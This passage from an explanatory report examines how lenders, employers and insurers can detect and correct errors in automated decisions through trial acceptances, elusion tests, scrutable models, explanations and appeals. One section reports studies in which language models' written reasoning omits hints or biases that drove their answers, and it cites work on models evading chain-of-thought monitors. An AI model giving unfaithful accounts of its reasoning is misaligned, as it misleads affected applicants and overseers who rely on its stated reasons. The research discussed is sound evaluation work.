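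After n outcomes, the lender's estimated repayment rate for the group is p. The value of carrying on in the best possible way is then

V(n, p) = max { p − c + γ [ p × V(after a repayment) + (1 − p) × V(after a default) ], 0 }

The term p − c is the expected profit on the next loan. The part in square brackets is the value of being able to use what the lender learns from that loan, and γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts the future. The lender should make the loan if the whole expression before the comma is positive, and otherwise stop lending to the group.

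Suppose 2 of the first 3 borrowers in a group repaid. In the example's units, the next loan has an expected loss of a third of a unit. But if that borrower repays, the estimated repayment rate rises to 3 in 4, and each later loan has an expected profit of half a unit. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, those later loans are worth about 50 units in total. The next loan is therefore worth making, because a two-thirds chance of gaining about 50 units far outweighs an expected loss of a third of a unit.

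Now suppose the lender has seen 300 outcomes, 200 of them repayments. The estimated rate is the same, but one more repayment would raise it only from 66.7% to 66.8%. There is little left to learn, so the lender should stop. Wei proves in general that the best policy is lenient at first, with the required estimated rate rising towards c as outcomes accumulate.

Even a lender following the best policy can give up on a good group. If the first few borrowers happen to default, the lender stops accepting people from that group and never finds out that it was unlucky. Whether it should ever stop completely depends on how it values future profits. Wei shows that a lender that cares only about its long-run average profit, without discounting later profits, should always keep some chance of accepting people, because a permanent gain, however small, outweighs any temporary cost of learning.

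*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the approach to applicants who differ from one another. If there are a limited number of applicant types, the lender runs a separate rule for each. If applicants' files are more detailed, a model predicts each applicant's chance of success, and the lender estimates the model's uncertainty by retraining it on resampled data and measuring how much its predictions vary. In tests on artificial and real data, including lending records, the version for a limited number of types needed no tuning and consistently earned more than the alternatives. The more general version was less sensitive to its settings than the alternatives were to theirs.

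A lender would have trouble following the rule exactly, because it requires each outcome to be known before the next decision. Loans can take years to repay, and the lender may make thousands more before the first borrower has repaid. The rule is also designed to maximise profit rather than measure errors. A lender following it would stop lending to some groups after bad luck, so the repayment rates recorded for those groups would tend to be too low. A random trial of fixed size is better for a reviewer who wants an unbiased estimate.

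### Considering candidates whom recruiters would pass over

In hiring, a trial can be much cheaper because an employer can interview someone without hiring them. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman used records from a Fortune 500 company to compare three ways of choosing whom to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science.

Human recruiters made the original choices. A conventional model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. An exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty, so it ranked an applicant with a less certain prediction above another with the same predicted chance. Both models updated their training data as outcomes came in.

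| Who chose | Estimated share of interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

The exploring model's hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the conventional model's, but both models did far better than the recruiters. When the exploring model had no information about race, ethnicity or sex, it also selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did.

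The researchers estimated these hiring rates by reweighting applicants the company had interviewed, not by running a live trial. The models could learn only from those applicants, so the exploring model never got an outcome for anyone the recruiters had turned away. The reweighting assumes that recruiters relied only on information in the data, which is plausible because they had seen little beyond the résumé. The researchers also compared strict and lenient recruiters, to whom the company assigned applicants at random, and found that among applicants near the margin, those with high scores from the exploring model had better hiring outcomes.

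Whether someone is hired is also the company's own judgment, so if its interviewers undervalued some candidates, the models would have learned to do the same. The researchers had performance ratings for only a small subset of the people hired, though higher model scores did seem to go with better ratings.

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes a live experiment at a large company recruiting software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm to predict who would pass its interviews. In randomly chosen cases, the algorithm overrode the human screeners, so some candidates the screeners would have rejected got an interview.

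These candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than candidates whom both the screeners and the algorithm favoured. The interviews were double-blind, which should have kept interviewers from marking down the algorithm's choices. The candidates were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, and more productive on the job. The gains came from people with unusual backgrounds for the role, such as those without a referral, previous experience or a degree from an elite college.

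This is good evidence that the screeners were rejecting strong candidates. But the company interviewed the rejected candidates the algorithm selected, not a random sample, so the experiment can't show how people rejected by both the screeners and the algorithm would have done.

Cowgill attributes the results to inconsistency among the human screeners, which allowed the algorithm to learn about unusual candidates. Screeners usually rejected such people but occasionally let one through, and the company recorded how that person did. The benefits were largest for candidates whom screeners had judged inconsistently. Any institution that replaces its screeners with an algorithm that always applies the same rule loses this source of information. Cowgill notes that deliberate experiments are more efficient than human inconsistency, and especially valuable where conditions keep changing. A lender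 that replaces its loan officers with an algorithm might therefore run a small permanent trial in which it accepts some applicants the algorithm would reject.

### Reading a sample from the rejected pile

Some errors can be found by reading the rejected applicants' files, without accepting anyone. Similarly, when software sorts documents for a lawsuit, lawyers read a random sample of those it set aside as irrelevant. They call this an elusion test because it estimates what share of the discarded documents are relevant and so eluded the search.

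A pile of documents can contain errors even if a sample from it has none. If a fraction p of the pile is wrong, the chance that 300 random documents include no errors is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. A reviewer who finds no errors in 300 documents can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size.

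If the software discarded 100,000 documents and a sample of 300 of them contained no relevant ones, about one per cent of the discarded documents, or 1,000, could still be relevant. If the software found only 1,000 relevant documents, it may have missed half of all the relevant ones. A reviewer should therefore compare the possible number of missed cases with the number found.

A lender can use the same test for processing errors. A loan officer reads 300 files chosen at random from the 6,000 rejected, looking for blank fields read as zeros and similar faults. If she finds none, the 6,000 could still contain about 60. If she finds six, the best estimate is 120, but the true number could plausibly be from about 45 to 260.

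The result depends on how reliably the reader spots faults. If she catches four in five and finds none in a sample of 300, the rejected files could still have a fault rate as high as about 1.25%. She may also be inclined to agree with a decision she can see, so the lender should hide the decisions and mix in some accepted files. An elusion test can estimate processing errors and show how often an expert would have decided differently, but it can't count outcome errors, because the reader can't tell from a file whether the applicant would have repaid.

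Sometimes the outcome happens whether or not anyone accepts the case. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) deals with software that trades crypto tokens on decentralised exchanges. When the software declines to buy a token, others keep trading it, and the trader can track its price. The paper contrasts this with decisions about loans, bail and jobs. Even for tokens, the price after a rejection isn't exactly what it would have been after a purchase, since a large purchase might itself have moved it.

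### Objections to accepting people by lottery

The lender's loss on 120 defaults is easy to calculate, but defaulting also harms the borrowers because, as Wei mentions, it damages their creditworthiness. Some of the 120 might have been better off if the lender had refused them, and the lender had reason to expect many defaults when it made the loans.

The 180 who repaid got loans they would not otherwise have had, and if the lender changes its policy, later applicants will benefit too. That doesn't compensate the people who defaulted. The lender can reduce the harm by excluding anyone who clearly can't afford the payments, telling borrowers that the loan is part of a trial, and agreeing not to pursue the debt or report a default. But each measure may also change who borrows or how they repay. For example, borrowers who know that a default has no consequences will probably default more often.

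Smaller loans limit the damage more directly. If the trial loans are a tenth of the usual size, the lender loses about a tenth as much on each default, and the borrower owes far less. But someone who can repay $500 might not manage $5,000, so the trial would provide much stronger evidence about small loans than about large ones. The lender could offer larger loans in stages to those who repay, but this would take longer and would never show how those who defaulted would have handled a larger loan.

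Another objection is that two applicants with identical files could apply on the same day and, purely by chance, only one would get a loan. Cowgill remarks that algorithms requiring deliberate randomisation are "sometimes viewed as taboo or unethical".

The usual alternative, rejecting both applicants, treats them equally but is no better for either. An applicant's chances may already depend on the luck of which officer opens the file, whereas a lottery gives everyone in a band the same recorded chance. The objection is stronger when chances differ between groups. Giving recent immigrants a higher chance because of where they come from could break discrimination law, even if the aim is to find out whether the lender has misjudged them. Selecting more applicants with short credit histories would reach many of the same people for a reason more closely related to lending.

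Trial acceptance is hardest to defend when other people would bear the risk. A court that released defendants by lottery might free someone who went on to hurt a stranger who had never agreed to take part. But if a court never tests its judgment, it may keep jailing people it could safely release. It can learn something from existing differences between judges without a lottery. For more evidence, it could limit a trial to borderline defendants and release them under supervision, but this would show only how they behave when supervised.

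The risk also varies within a single field. A hospital could give a blood test to a random share of the patients doctors would not have tested, at little risk to those patients. Passing a catheter into the heart arteries of people with no symptoms would be much harder to justify.

A trial that is too small is also hard to defend, because it exposes people to harm without answering the question. If the lender made only 30 trial loans and 18 borrowers repaid, the interval for the group's repayment rate would run from about 42% to 78%. Twelve people would have defaulted, and the lender still wouldn't know whether the rate was above 70%.

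## Making the system's reasons open to inspection

A rejected applicant could spot some faults by reading her own file, which is cheaper than lending to rejected applicants to find them. Suppose a lender awards points for each item on a loan application and accepts anyone who scores at least 600. A nurse who has worked at the same hospital for 96 months applies, but the lender's website loses her answer to "months in job" and its software reads the blank as zero.

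| Item | Value the software read | Her points | Most points available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | – | 410 | 410 |
| Income | $48,000 | 60 | 80 |
| Debt payments | 30% of income | 50 | 80 |
| Missed payments | None in two years | 50 | 50 |
| Months in job | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Total | | 570 | 665 |

Anyone with 60 months or more in a job gets the full 45 points, so the nurse should have scored 615 and got the loan. Her rejection is a processing error. She knows how long she has worked at the hospital but can't see the zero, and the lender's staff, who can see it, have no reason to doubt it.

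### What scrutability means

A system is scrutable to the extent that people can examine what information it has about a case and why it decided as it did, and correct its mistakes. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, developed the idea in the 1990s for software that adapts to its users, such as a teaching program that estimates what each student knows. *Learner Control* defines a scrutable learner model as one that lets the student see the program's estimates and the processes that produced them. The student also needs tools to correct the estimates, try out changes and undo them. The program also needs to explain unfamiliar terms, because a student who has never heard of a "minuend" can't tell whether the program has correctly estimated her understanding of it.

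*Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) describes a woman called Jane whose electronic newspaper selects stories about films it predicts she will like. To find out why it selected them, Jane needs to see the stored value for her interest in those films and a record of what contributed to it, such as her past ratings or her orders from a film service.

Unlike Jane, who has no reason to lie about films, a borrower would have a reason to lie about her income if she could overwrite it. A lender can therefore let the nurse see and challenge every value, but it should ask for evidence, such as a letter from the hospital, before changing any of them.

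Scrutability differs from transparency, which means only that the lender discloses something. The lender could accurately list the four items it scores on a web page, and the nurse still wouldn't learn about the zero. An explanation gives a reason, such as "length of employment", but she might take that to mean eight years isn't long enough. If the system is testable, an auditor can submit the application with the field blank, then with 0, then with 96. This would expose the fault, but the nurse still wouldn't know that it had affected her.

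Inspecting a system's reasons also takes effort from the people who use it. *Scrutable AIED*, a chapter on educational software, treats the effort a learner must make as part of scrutability, and proposes benchmark questions that a learner should be able to answer about the system. A lender could run a similar check by planting faults in a few invented files and counting how many of the faults ordinary applicants find.

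### What has to be open

| What a person can see | In the nurse's case | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as the software read them | Months in job: 0 | The value is wrong |
| Source of each input | A blank on the web form, converted to 0 | The software supplied the zero, not the nurse |
| Rule or weights | 0 points for 0 months, 45 for 60 or more | The error cost her 45 points |
| Cut-off | 600 | The error changed the decision |
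| Model version | Version 4, in use since 1 March | Which other applicants to check |
| Override | None | No loan officer had a separate reason to reject her |

The nurse needs only the first row to spot the fault. A loan officer who saw the same zero might assume that the nurse had just started work, so the officer also needs the second row. The model version also matters for checking a single decision, because if the lender has since changed its points, today's system may not reproduce her 570.

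Several common kinds of explanation would not reveal that the software had the wrong figure for an applicant's months in her job. A letter saying that her score was too low doesn't mention her job. A chart of the factors that matter most across all applicants might rank months in job last, because most applicants have similar figures. Even an accurate account of the calculation may not help, because the software calculated correctly from the figure it had.

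Similar problems can arise in research data. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) uses a set of American credit records in which −7 and −8 stand for special cases. The model treated these codes as ordinary numbers, so it could group a record coded −8 with records that had very low values. Sudjianto and Burakov point this out but did not test whether handling the codes differently would change their results.

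### Readable models and explanations fitted afterwards

The points table is a scorecard, a model that people can read directly. People can also directly read an additive model, which gives each characteristic its own curve and adds up the results. The later pneumonia model that linked asthma to lower risk was additive. An opaque model is either secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. Analysts often explain an opaque model by fitting a simpler one that imitates its outputs.

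Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using a second model to explain a black box model when the stakes are high. If the second model always matched the first, the lender could use it and discard the first. Since it doesn't, some explanations must be wrong. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a reader can't tell which. A reviewer looking for faults also has to check two models instead of one.

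An explanation can match an opaque model's outputs and still misdescribe how that model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts and parole boards use to predict rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, with race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may be linked to race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

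Long lists of inputs also make processing errors more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). In slides from a later talk, Rudin (2021) cites the case of Glenn Rodriguez, whom a parole board turned down because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. A short scorecard has fewer entries to get wrong, and a prisoner could recalculate the score himself.

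Rudin disputes the common objection that readable models lose accuracy because they leave out information, calling this trade-off a myth for data made up of meaningful, well-prepared characteristics. A model with three rules, using only age and past crimes, predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS did. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped the team correct the data, which improved accuracy much more.

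Recent evidence supports a weaker version of her claim. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models remain competitive on data in tables, but perform worse when the outcome depends on combinations of many characteristics. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight. On one dataset, logistic regression, a readable model, scored 0.701 and XGBoost, an opaque method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974. But a single decision tree, also readable, scored 0.932 on the second dataset, so most of the gap came from choosing the wrong readable model.

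*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for sorting cases into classes, such as repaid and defaulted, so a lender can't look up the right method in advance. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) proposes using an opaque model to identify the most useful characteristics, then building a small readable model from them. It reports that this keeps the predictive performance. It also warns that additive models with added interactions can contain patterns that contradict financial intuition, so a model that people can read may still need correcting.

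The strongest recent challenge to readable methods comes from models that developers train in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. The lender gives such a model its past borrowers' records along with the new application, and the model predicts default without further training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 default datasets, and two of the pretrained models had the best average results. Their lead was largest when there were few records or few defaults. According to the paper's review of earlier work, readable methods are often only slightly less accurate.

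These models make scrutiny harder in a new way. The nurse can't look up a weight for "months in job" because there isn't one, and her score depends partly on which other people's records the lender supplied. To reproduce the decision, a reviewer would need the full table of those records as well as the model version.

In lending, benchmarks like these mostly cover people who got credit, so a small lead is weak evidence that a model is more accurate for the people it rejects. Being able to read the model matters most in those cases.

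### How lenders calculate reasons for a refusal

A lender that gives reasons has to turn one score into a short list of characteristics. It usually does this by comparing the rejected applicant with someone else and finding where she lost the most points. The choice of comparison can change the answer:

| Item | Nurse's points | Shortfall from the maximum | Shortfall from applicants who just passed |
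|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 20 | −5 |
| Debt payments | 50 | 30 | 25 |
| Missed payments | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Months in job | 0 | 45 | 15 |

The last column is for a hypothetical case in which applicants who just passed averaged 605 points, including 15 for months in job because many of them had changed jobs recently. Her main problem is her job when she is measured against the maximum, but her debts when she is measured against those applicants. In the second case, a letter that gave only the main reason would not mention the blank field.

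With a scorecard, subtraction gives the shortfall on each characteristic. In an opaque model, the effect of one characteristic can depend on the others, so analysts often use Shapley values, a method from game theory. They start with an accepted applicant's file and replace its characteristics with the rejected applicant's, one group at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. They repeat this for every possible order and average the changes for each group. These averages add up to the difference between the two applicants' scores.

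Sudjianto and Burakov used simulated credit records with six groups of characteristics to test how much the main reason for a rejection depends on which accepted applicants are used for comparison. Their model rejected the riskiest 20% of applicants. In each of five runs, they compared each of 400 rejected applicants with 50 who had narrowly passed. When they chose the 50 at random, missed payments were the main reason for 57% of rejections and revolving credit, such as credit cards, for 26%. When they instead chose the 50 most similar to the rejected applicant, the main reason changed for 32% of applicants. Replacing the model's scores with the true risks, which they knew because they had simulated the data, changed the main reason for only about 7%.

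One applicant had recently fallen more than 90 days behind on an account and was using 53% of her available revolving credit. The figures below are in log odds of default, and positive numbers count against her.

| Comparison group | Missed payments | Revolving credit | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random applicants who narrowly passed | 1.87 | −0.07 | 1.76 |
| Similar applicants who narrowly passed | 0.61 | 1.14 | 1.75 |

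The similar applicants had all missed payments too, but used only 27% of their credit on average, so her borrowing stood out. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. Both sets of figures are correct for their comparison groups, so showing that the parts add up to the gap doesn't settle which reason the lender should give. A lender should therefore record the comparison group along with the reason.

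Their paper also proposes a measure of something different, how much an item adds to what the rest of the file already shows about default:

conditional weight of evidence = log odds(default | whole file) − log odds(default | file without the item)

Suppose applicants with otherwise identical files default 10% of the time, and learning this applicant's card use raises the estimate to 20%. The odds of default rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, whose natural logarithm is 0.81. This value is evidence about risk, and Sudjianto and Burakov stress that it is not a reason for refusal. If two fields record the same missed payment, each has a value of zero because it adds no information once the other is known, even if that payment explains the whole refusal.

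Missing outcomes distort this measure as well. In the simulation, an earlier policy had accepted 69% of applicants. Among applicants the newer model rejected, the true measure averaged 0.19 for revolving credit and 0.47 for missed payments. Calculating it from the accepted population raised these averages by about 0.54 and 0.74. The earlier policy had rejected many heavy borrowers, so the remaining people with otherwise similar files looked safer and heavy borrowing looked worse by comparison.

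The size of a contribution is also a poor guide to whether it changed the decision. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tried to identify decisions that depended on protected characteristics such as sex. Ranking decisions by those characteristics' share of the explanation gave an AUC of 0.265, worse than chance. An applicant far below the cut-off would be rejected whatever the share. Ranking by how far the score moved when those characteristics were changed gave an AUC of 0.963, but this figure is inflated because the test used the same change to define which decisions depended on them.

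### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation shows an applicant a change that would have led to acceptance. Software finds this change by searching for one that takes the score over the cut-off, whereas in a counterfactual audit the auditor chooses which detail to change.

Either of two changes would be enough for the nurse. Sixty months in her job would bring her to 615, and cutting her debt payments to below 20% of her income, which earns the full 80 points, would bring her to exactly 600. If the lender mentions her time in the job, she will see immediately that something is wrong. But software that looks for the most practical change will probably suggest cutting her debt payments, since she can't speed up five years of employment. She might then spend her savings paying off a loan to make up for a fault on the lender's website.

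Even when every value is right, such an explanation only describes the rule. Suppose the lender tells a recent immigrant that it would have accepted her with eight years of credit history. This is true and gives her something to aim for, but 90% of the recent immigrants in the running example would repay, so the rule that excludes her is a policy error. She could wait six years to satisfy it without anyone checking whether it was sensible.

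A reviewer can learn more from these explanations by collecting them. If thousands of rejected applicants needed only a longer credit history to be approved, the lender has found a group worth including in a trial. If an explanation implies that applicants would have been approved with a lower income, that is a strong sign that the model has learned a false pattern.

### Reasons written by a language model

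If a language model rejects an application and then writes a reason, that reason is more generated text, not a record of the calculation behind the decision. A tester can check it by changing one detail in the application and seeing whether the decision changes and whether the stated reason mentions that detail.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

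In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found something similar in hiring. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, models favoured Black and female candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. There was no sign of this in the models' written reasoning. The résumé study by Castleman and colleagues also found models giving untrue reasons for their choices.

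*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) argues that written reasoning is more informative when a model can't reach the answer without it. A model needs written steps for a long calculation, but it can reject a résumé without them. All these tests used models that developers have since replaced, so a lender would have to repeat them on its own model. Until then, it should treat a stated reason as a claim to test. It is safer to have a scorecard make the decision and the language model put the scorecard's reasons into plain English.

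### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored, and it isn't enough to say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. As Sudjianto and Burakov note, the official commentary allows a lender to compare her with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants, so two lenders could lawfully give the nurse different reasons.

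The same commentary says a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. "Length of employment" would therefore probably be an acceptable reason for refusing the nurse, but she would have to guess that the lender had recorded zero months.

European law comes closer to requiring what she needs. The 1995 data protection directive, which Kay cited in support of scrutability, gave people the right to see their data in intelligible form, with any available information about where it came from. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced it, also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions.

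The EU Court of Justice interpreted that right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough for her to understand which of her data the assessment had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company that made the assessment claims the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much she can see.

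Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment, where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. The Act's duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Because Article 86 depends on a system being classed as high-risk, applicants probably can't rely on it before then.

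## Using appeals and human review to find and correct errors

Once the nurse knows that the lender recorded zero months in her job, she can send a letter from the hospital and ask for a new decision. A decision is contestable if the person it affects can challenge it before someone with the power to change it. An appeal may get the nurse her loan. Appeals also give the lender evidence about its rejections, but only from people who chose to appeal.

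### What a successful appeal shows

Suppose 120 of the 6,000 rejected applicants appeal and a reviewer decides that 60 of them should have got a loan. By the reviewer's standard, at least 60 rejections were wrong. The appeals don't show how many of the other 5,880 rejections were wrong, so they don't justify applying the same 50% to all 6,000 and concluding that 3,000 were wrong. Even if the reviewer was right about all 120, the total could be anywhere from 60, if none of the other applicants should have got a loan, to 5,940, if all of them should have.

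People who appeal are not typical of rejected applicants. The nurse appealed because she knew she had worked at the hospital for eight years, while someone with large debts and missed payments has less reason to bother. Appeals therefore tend to succeed more often than reviews of all rejected applicants would. But some people with good cases don't appeal because they don't know they can, or because they have already borrowed elsewhere.

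The success rate of appeals also depends on what the reviewer counts as wrong. A document such as an employer's letter can prove a processing error, but not that the applicant would have repaid. If a reviewer approves a borderline applicant without finding a fault in the original decision, the approval is a second opinion and doesn't prove that the rejection was wrong.

To learn about the other 5,880 applicants, the lender can have the same reviewer read a random sample of their files, as in an elusion test. If she finds 12 wrong rejections among 300 files (4%), the best estimate for the whole group is about 235. She will probably miss some errors unless she also asks these applicants for documents, because people who appeal send evidence that isn't in the original file.

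### Appeals against health insurers

American health insurers provide some of the best public figures on appeals. Many require prior authorization, so they must approve a treatment before the patient gets it. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of the public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Its insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to the American Hospital Association's news item *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026).

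The table compares these appeals with appeals in traditional Medicare and in "marketplace" plans, which people buy for themselves. Most of the figures come from two analyses by the health research organisation KFF, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* and *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. The success rate for traditional Medicare comes from Healthcare Finance News' *Medicare Advantage insurers made about 50 million prior authorization determinations in 2023*. The last row comes from a summary of another KFF analysis, *Prior authorizations are variable across ACA marketplace plans* (2026).

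| Decision | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7%, at least in part |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorization | 6.4% (2022) | 29% |
| Marketplace plans, claims for payment, 2024 | Under 1% | 34% |
| Marketplace plans, prior authorization, 2025 | – | 43% on average |

In Medicare Advantage, about 470,000 denials were appealed, and insurers reversed about 380,000 of them. By the insurers' own standard, at least 9% of all denials were therefore wrong. The share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 3.6 million denials that were not appealed.

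Appeals may succeed often because insurers deny requests too readily, or because doctors often leave out a document and supply it on appeal. In the second case, the first decision was reasonable given the file. The share of Medicare Advantage denials that led to an appeal rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and AHA describes the 2024 success rate as similar to previous years. If only the strongest cases had led to appeals earlier, the extra appeals should have succeeded less often. This suggests that many of the denials that nobody appealed were also wrong, though the requests and the insurers' rules may also have changed.

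A system can make many errors and still receive few appeals, because people may not know they can challenge its decisions. Only four in ten consumers believe they have a legal right to have a government agency or an outside medical expert review a denial, according to KFF research reported by MedCity News (2025). Job applicants may know even less. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi* cites experts who suggest there have been few lawsuits over hiring software because many applicants don't know that employers use it.

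The lender should therefore compare the people who appeal with everyone it rejected. The 500 recent immigrants in the running example are a twelfth of the 6,000, so about 10 of the 120 appeals would come from them if they appealed at the same rate as everyone else. If only two do, the lender can't rely on appeals to find its mistakes about that group. It should also log the ground for each appeal, the new evidence and the reason for the reviewer's decision, because several successful appeals about the same field suggest a fault that affects other people.

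### Whether reviewers notice a system's mistakes

If reviewers usually agree with whatever score they see, few appeals will succeed even when many rejections are wrong. Research on whether reviewers defer to scores in this way has produced mixed results.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and the researchers later worked out what they should have been. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They also had information that the score didn't include, such as what the caller had told them. The study shows that experienced staff can notice some errors, but it doesn't show that they catch most of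 them.

An experiment on hiring was less encouraging. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates, with or without simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The résumés were comparable in quality, so participants often had little reason to disagree with the recommendation. The result is therefore good evidence that people defer when candidates seem equal, but weaker evidence that they would overlook an obvious mistake.

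Reviewers seem to help most when they have information the system lacks. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better when people were more accurate than the system on their own, and worse when the system was more accurate. A reviewer with the hospital's letter has more information about the nurse's job than the lender's model had, but a reviewer with only the original file probably has no advantage in guessing whether she will repay.

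It may also help if reviewers decide before they see the score. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting advice. Taken together, the three methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simply explaining the advice did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. The task was to choose healthier ingredients for meals, so a lender would need to check whether the method works for loans.

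A lender could have the reviewer read the original application and the new evidence, record a decision, and only then look at the score. She could change her decision after seeing the score, but she would have to write down why. She should not be the person who made the original decision, and she needs enough time and authority to reverse it.

The lender can test whether a reviewer finds wrongful rejections by giving her 100 rejections with planted faults and 100 sound ones. If she reverses 60 of the faulty rejections and 10 of the sound ones, her reviews are useful. If she reverses 30 of each, they are no better than choosing rejections to reverse at random.

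### Correcting an error, step by step

A successful appeal corrects one decision. The lender also needs to correct the cause and find the other people it affected:

1. Decide whether the rejection was a processing error, a policy error or an outcome error.
2. Find everyone the same error affected, including people who didn't appeal.
3. Reopen their cases.
4. Repair the data, rule, label or cut-off that caused the error.
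5. Rerun the test that exposed it.

The right fix depends on the kind of error. For a processing error, the lender corrects the software or the record. For a policy error, such as rejecting the 2,000 applicants just below the cut-off when 75% of them would repay, the lender lowers the cut-off or changes how the model scores that group. A single outcome error may need no fix, because even a good policy produces some. If many similar applicants turn out to be good borrowers, the lender should check for a policy error.

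In the nurse's case, the reviewer finds the processing error by comparing her web form with the scoring record. The lender stops automatically rejecting applications in which "months in job" is blank, so that the fault does no more damage while it looks for other affected applicants.

The lender has to find the affected applications by searching the original forms for blanks, because a zero in the scoring records can also mean that the applicant had just started a job. Suppose it finds 240 forms with blanks among the 6,000 rejected applications. Time in the job is worth at most 45 points, so only applicants who scored at least 555 could reach the cut-off of 600, and the lender contacts them first. It asks each applicant for the missing figure, checks the answers and calculates new scores. Ninety of the 240 move above the cut-off.

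The fault therefore changed the decision for 90 people. The other 150 also had a wrong figure on file, but the lender would have rejected them anyway under its current rule. Suppose only six of the 90 had appealed. Their appeals would have revealed the fault, but the lender would have had to search its records to find the other 84.

Reopening a case means making the decision again with the correct figure, not just inviting the person to reapply. Some of the 90 will no longer want a loan, and others may have lost their jobs or taken on new debts. The lender should still tell them that the original refusal was a mistake. It should also check borrowers it accepted despite a false zero, because it may have charged them a higher interest rate than their correct score justified.

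When the lender reruns the test on the nurse's application, the system should ask for the missing figure if the field is blank, and give a score of 570 for 0 months and 615 for 96 months. The lender should repeat its other tests too, in case the repair has caused a new fault.

### Why retraining alone may not remove the fault

Retraining the model on recent data would not solve the problem, because the software would still convert the blank into a false zero before the model receives it.

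Retraining could also create a new error. Suppose the lender's past borrowers include 60 with a false zero, of whom 57 repaid, and 40 who really had just started a job, of whom 30 repaid. The model can't distinguish the two groups, so it estimates that people with zero months in a job repay 87% of the time, while the true rate for new starters is 75%. The false zeros raise the estimate because those borrowers had to be strong in every other respect to get a loan. The 90 people the fault excluded don't affect the estimate because they have no repayment outcomes.

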